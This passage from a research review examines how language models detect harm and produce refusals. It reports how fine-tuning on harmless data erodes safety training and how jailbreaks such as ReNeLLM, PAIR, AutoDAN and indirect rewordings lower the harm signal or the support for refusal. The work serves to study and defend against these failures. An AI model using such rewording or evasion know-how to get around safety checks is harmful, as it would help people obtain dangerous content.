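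Harmful and harmless prompts were already separable in the base models, and probe AUROC did not systematically improve in the chat models. The MLP contribution to refusal was larger in the chat model than in the base model in all 18 pairs. It also shifted to later layers. The last quarter of the layers provided a median of 23% of the positive contribution in base models and 64% in chat models. Weng and colleagues conclude that training after pretraining mainly strengthens the production of refusals, not the recognition of harm.

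The increase in support for refusal is well established, and safety training is meant to produce it. The claim that recognition did not improve is less secure. Maruyama and Pace's results show that a probe can score highly on an untrained model from words alone, and an AUROC that starts near 1 has little room to rise. Repeating the comparison with matched pairs would show whether chat models are better than base models at the harder distinctions. The team also read the base and chat models at different positions, although the increase in refusal support persisted in all six pairs where they used the same input and position.

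### Which safety behaviours survive further training

A model can stop refusing harmful requests after further training on harmless data. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah et al., 2026) argues that stock refusals are easy to lose because they are nearly the same for every request. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to 1,000 harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

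In one experiment, models learned a fixed refusal within about 100 training steps, as fast as they learned an unrelated fixed sentence. Both targets also produced much larger gradients, which determine the size of training updates, than replies written for each request. At the output layer, the gradient was about eight times as large for the fixed refusal as for the tailored replies.

In the main experiment, the team trained three base models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. The replies to the harmful instructions were fixed refusals, an instruction-tuned model's usual responses, or "natural" replies that explained why the particular request was harmful. The team then trained each model on another 10,000 harmless instructions. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that got harmful replies before and after this second stage.

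| Replies used in safety training | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusals | 49% → 75% | 24% → 87% | 42% → 80% |
| Usual responses | 47% → 64% | 18% → 73% | 38% → 69% |
| Natural replies | 29% → 59% | 11% → 70% | 35% → 61% |

Natural replies gave the lowest harmful rate in every column, but some of that advantage came from a lower rate before the second stage. On Qwen, the harmful rate rose by 30 points after natural replies and by 26 points after fixed refusals. All three models still kept a larger share of their earlier safe-reply rate after the second stage with natural replies than with fixed refusals. The share was 58% against 50% on Qwen, 33% against 18% on Mistral, and 61% against 35% on Llama. All the models became much less safe with either type of reply.

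The scoring also matters, because a reply that explains a danger can sound safe and still contain usable details. When the team rescored replies from the Llama models, it found actionable harmful content in 27.5% of those from a model without the safety training, 23.5% after training on fixed refusals and 20.8% after training on natural replies. By this measure, the safety training reduced harmful content less than the main table suggests.

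Preference training, which rewards a model for choosing the safer of two replies, did not make refusals last. One Mistral model gave almost no harmful replies after such training, but its rate of harmful replies rose to 75% after further training on harmless data, or 71% when the team had chosen more natural replies. A test immediately after safety training is therefore weak evidence of how long refusals will last.

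Zhang and colleagues did not use a harmfulness probe, so their results show how long a behaviour lasts but not whether the representation behind it changed. Other work suggests that refusals disappear before the representation changes. Zhao and colleagues found that harm scores barely changed when fine-tuning removed refusals. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports a similar result in three code-writing models. After harmful fine-tuning, the models complied with most of 300 harmful cybersecurity requests, but probes still separated these requests from 300 harmless ones. Neither result rules out the possibility that the probes detect wording rather than harmfulness.

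### The case for acting on what models already represent

If a model already detects many kinds of harm, training it to refuse when it detects harm could fix several failures at once. Developers would not need examples of every language or jailbreak style, because the model would refuse any request it detected as harmful. The fine-tuning results support this approach, as do the requests that FlexiDepth answered despite a positive danger margin.

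Chua and colleagues found that even when a successful jailbreak had lowered the harm reading on the prompt, the reading often rose again over the first 32 tokens of the answer. It reached about the level of openly harmful answers for attacks that used a persona or another model's rewriting, but rose less for attacks hidden in code. This rise offers another chance to act, although the model had usually committed to answering by then.

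Their method, HARC, fine-tunes a model so that the harm and refusal readings rise together, both on the prompt and during the answer. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine similarities of the activations to the two directions, and $m$ a target level. For a harmful prompt, the loss is:

$$L_h = \max(0, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

HARC cut the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak by a factor of about 4.7 on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, without increasing refusals of harmless requests. This does not show that the link between detection and refusal was the only problem, because HARC trains the model's representation of harm as well as its response to it. The first term in the loss penalises a low harm reading. Another part of the training uses examples of written refusals.

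### The case for improving the representation

Training a model to act on its harm signal cannot help when the signal is too weak. Karne tested this by writing each of his 647 harmful requests in three forms with the same aim, one blunt, one direct and one indirect. Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

Gemma's harm reading fell along with its refusals. Requests that it answered had average readings between 1.2 and 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for ordinary prompts, while those it refused averaged between 3.1 and 4.9, using the standard deviation for ordinary prompts. For the 344 requests that Gemma refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one, the reading was an average of 3.8 standard deviations lower in the softer form. Two automated graders both judged at least one answer harmful for 86% of these requests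 when they compared it with the original request, so the softer versions were not simply milder requests.

Karne's harmfulness direction flagged only about a quarter of the indirect requests at the 1% threshold, so a model that refused exactly the flagged requests would still answer most of the indirect ones.

He then tried to use training to remove the dependence on wording, using Qwen3Guard, a separate safety classifier. The table shows results for different training data, with the threshold reset each time to flag 1% of ordinary prompts.

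| Training data | Indirect harmful requests caught | Indirect harmless requests flagged | XSTest harmless questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

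The first column covers new requests that Gemma had answered. Varying the wording of both classes worked far better than adding more harmful requests in one style. The hard negatives backfired because they were mostly indirect requests about sensitive subjects, so the guard learned to treat that style as safe. Training on both classes also made the guard's harm readings nearly the same for requests that Gemma answered and requests it refused, which suggests that the representation itself had changed. Karne did not train Gemma on this data, so it is still unknown whether doing so would improve a chat model's refusals.

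### Choosing between the two repairs

Neither repair is likely to be enough for every attack. Weng and colleagues scored jailbreaks on detection and support for refusal, and found that the attacks avoided refusal in different ways. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it inside another task, produced the weakest harm signal and succeeded most often. PAIR and AutoDAN produced a stronger harm signal but still little support for refusal.

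They also used the two scores to decide which reminder, if any, to add to a prompt before the model answered. They tested this on eight models, mostly with prompts the models had previously handled wrongly.

| Signal used to choose the reminder | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused, from those previously refused |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 96% | 89% |
| Harm detection only | 40% | 74% |
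| Support for refusal only | 37% | 67% |
| Both | 35% | 56% |

Using both scores helped most with wrongful refusals. This fits the view that the scores carry different information, but their success at choosing a reminder does not prove that either one identifies the cause of a failure.

A builder can compare the repairs by fine-tuning two copies of the same model to refuse harmful requests. The first copy trains on harmful requests that the probe already scores well above matched harmless ones, and the second on harmful requests that the probe scores no higher than their harmless matches. Both get the same number of examples, including harmless requests with ordinary answers. The builder then tests both copies on languages and jailbreak styles left out of training. If the first copy improves as much as the second without refusing more harmless requests, the main problem was probably a missing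 link between detecting harm and refusing. If only the second improves, the model needed a better representation of harm. Testing both again after another round of fine-tuning on harmless data would show which improvement lasts.
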